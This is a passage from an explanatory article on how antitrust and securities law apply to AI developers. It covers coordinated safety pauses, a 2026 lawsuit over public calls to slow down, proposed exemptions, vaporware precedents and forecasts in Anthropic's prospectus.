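| "We will slow down if they do" | An FTC case over the invitation, or evidence of an agreement if rivals accept |
| Each developer separately hires the same auditor, who can order a pause | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
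| Several developers sign an agreement to pause | High |
| "Congress should make all of us slow down" | Little, because companies may petition the government together |

Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that courts could treat a signed pause as an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did weigh the pause's effects, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead also notes that the commitments, notices and inspections needed to make a pause work would prove that an agreement existed.

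A lawsuit is testing how far public remarks alone can establish an agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking developers to slow down and requesting a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

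The complaint cites no internal documents and calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Asking for permission first can therefore weaken a company's legal position.

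Musk's three words are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But the companies could have worked together on safety without agreeing to release less. To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions less valuable. That will be hard, because the companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn.

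### Proposals for an exemption

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argued for clearer legal protection for cooperation between AI labs, because fear of prosecution can deter even lawful cooperation. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on the subject, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presented it mainly as a defence against China, but it would also let companies agree to delay training or releasing a model in order to reduce risks listed in the bill, such as attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control.

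The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting, but would not need its approval. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. A market leader might struggle to prove that about a pause that also protected its lead. The government could also seek an injunction if the delay seemed likely to increase overall risk, which might happen if less careful developers caught up. The notices would be confidential, so competitors outside the agreement could not learn from them that anyone was slowing down.

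*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill. By then the idea had powerful opponents. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, offered as his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. The following month the administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

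Official guidance has more support than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry in 2026 into how competitors may collaborate, and several respondents asked them to protect work on AI safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Companies can already ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but according to Just Security, the answer often takes months, and the model in question may have been replaced by then.

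European developers cannot ask for a waiver of the kind Amodei wants. Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The Commission has since offered some protection for standards that competitors set together, but only for sustainability standards.

### False announcements of future products

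A company can also break antitrust law without inviting anyone to cooperate. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, and a false announcement might do that if it persuades customers to wait. Control Data made this complaint against IBM, but the companies settled.

The question came up again in February 1995, when Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve a 1994 settlement between the Justice Department and Microsoft in a case about software licences. He refused partly because the settlement did nothing about vaporware, meaning products announced before they are ready. The department argued that announcing a product early is unlawful only if the company knows the announcement is false and it helps the company gain, keep or use market power. An appeals court overruled Sporkin that June because a judge could not reject a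 settlement for failing to address false announcements that the government had not accused Microsoft of making.

A private lawsuit over Microsoft's promotion of MS-DOS 5.0 got further. Microsoft began promoting this version of its operating system in 1990, soon after a competitor brought out DR DOS 5.0, but did not release it until June 1991. Caldera, which had since bought DR DOS, sued in 1996 and alleged that Microsoft had misled customers about the new version to stop them from switching. In November 1999 a judge allowed that claim to go to trial, but the companies settled two months later.

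Neither dispute established that Microsoft had broken the law, but they suggest when an AI developer might. If a company that dominates the sale of AI to businesses announced a model it had no plan to train, and customers put off signing with a start-up as a result, the start-up could have a strong case. A case over Musk's late Grok models would be weak, since xAI had no monopoly and nobody has shown that Musk disbelieved the release dates he gave. Altman's 2023 remark about giant models was a general forecast and gave customers no product to wait for. A false statement that frightens competitors without affecting customers is also harder to challenge, because competitors can do their own research before giving up.

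### Forecasts before and after a listing

Since 1995, a federal statute has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, which include management's plans and forecasts of capital expenditure. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and names the important things that could go wrong. Even without such warnings, shareholders generally have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The statute covers forecasts such as "our data centre will reach one gigawatt", but not statements of present fact such as "our data centre is running at one gigawatt".

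Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the legal protection it gives to companies' forecasts. Buyers can sue over a material error in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but the company takes a much greater risk than it would with a later forecast.

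The risk of liability to investors can deter dishonest companies from making false forecasts without deterring honest companies from making real ones. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of shares partly on the strength of a capacity forecast, and the price falls by 10% when the capacity fails to appear. Buyers could claim up to $2 billion. If a company that invented its forecast has a 30% chance of having to pay that sum, its expected cost is $600 million. An honest company that was unlucky might have a 2% chance, or an expected cost of $40 million. If the forecast is worth $300 million to either company, only the honest one can expect to gain from making it.

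A private developer faces less risk when its executives talk to the press. Federal law also forbids fraud in the sale of private shares, but investors usually have to prove intent, and most people own no shares on which to base a claim. Once the developer prepares to go public, the law also restricts what it can say outside the prospectus. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering, Google added the article to its prospectus and so became liable for any errors in it.

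SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, while OpenAI is expected to follow in 2027, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Musk's November prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic therefore came from the head of a listed company. Shareholders who sued over it would probably still have to prove that he knew it was false, so the listing makes his forecasts only slightly more believable. His statements about capacity that is already running carry more legal risk now than in January.

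### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its $131 billion in cash. These figures do not show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's February warning about ordering too much compute, because the warning concerned a single year's bill and Anthropic will pay over many years. But its total commitments now exceed the $750 billion that, as of September, OpenAI was planning to spend by 2030, though the two companies may count different things.

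According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also makes clearer that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which matches its public call in June. Yet its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, the development that led it to call for a way to pause. The company warns that it will lose to competitors if it does not build such AI.

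The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than the spending commitments. Companies can be sued for omitting a risk from a prospectus but are seldom sued for listing an unnecessary one, and Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's. The commitments are existing obligations, and Anthropic would be liable for misstating them. A competitor can therefore trust the total commitment figure much more than anything Amodei says in an interview. But before changing its own plans, it would also want to know how much of the compute Anthropic could cancel or resell.
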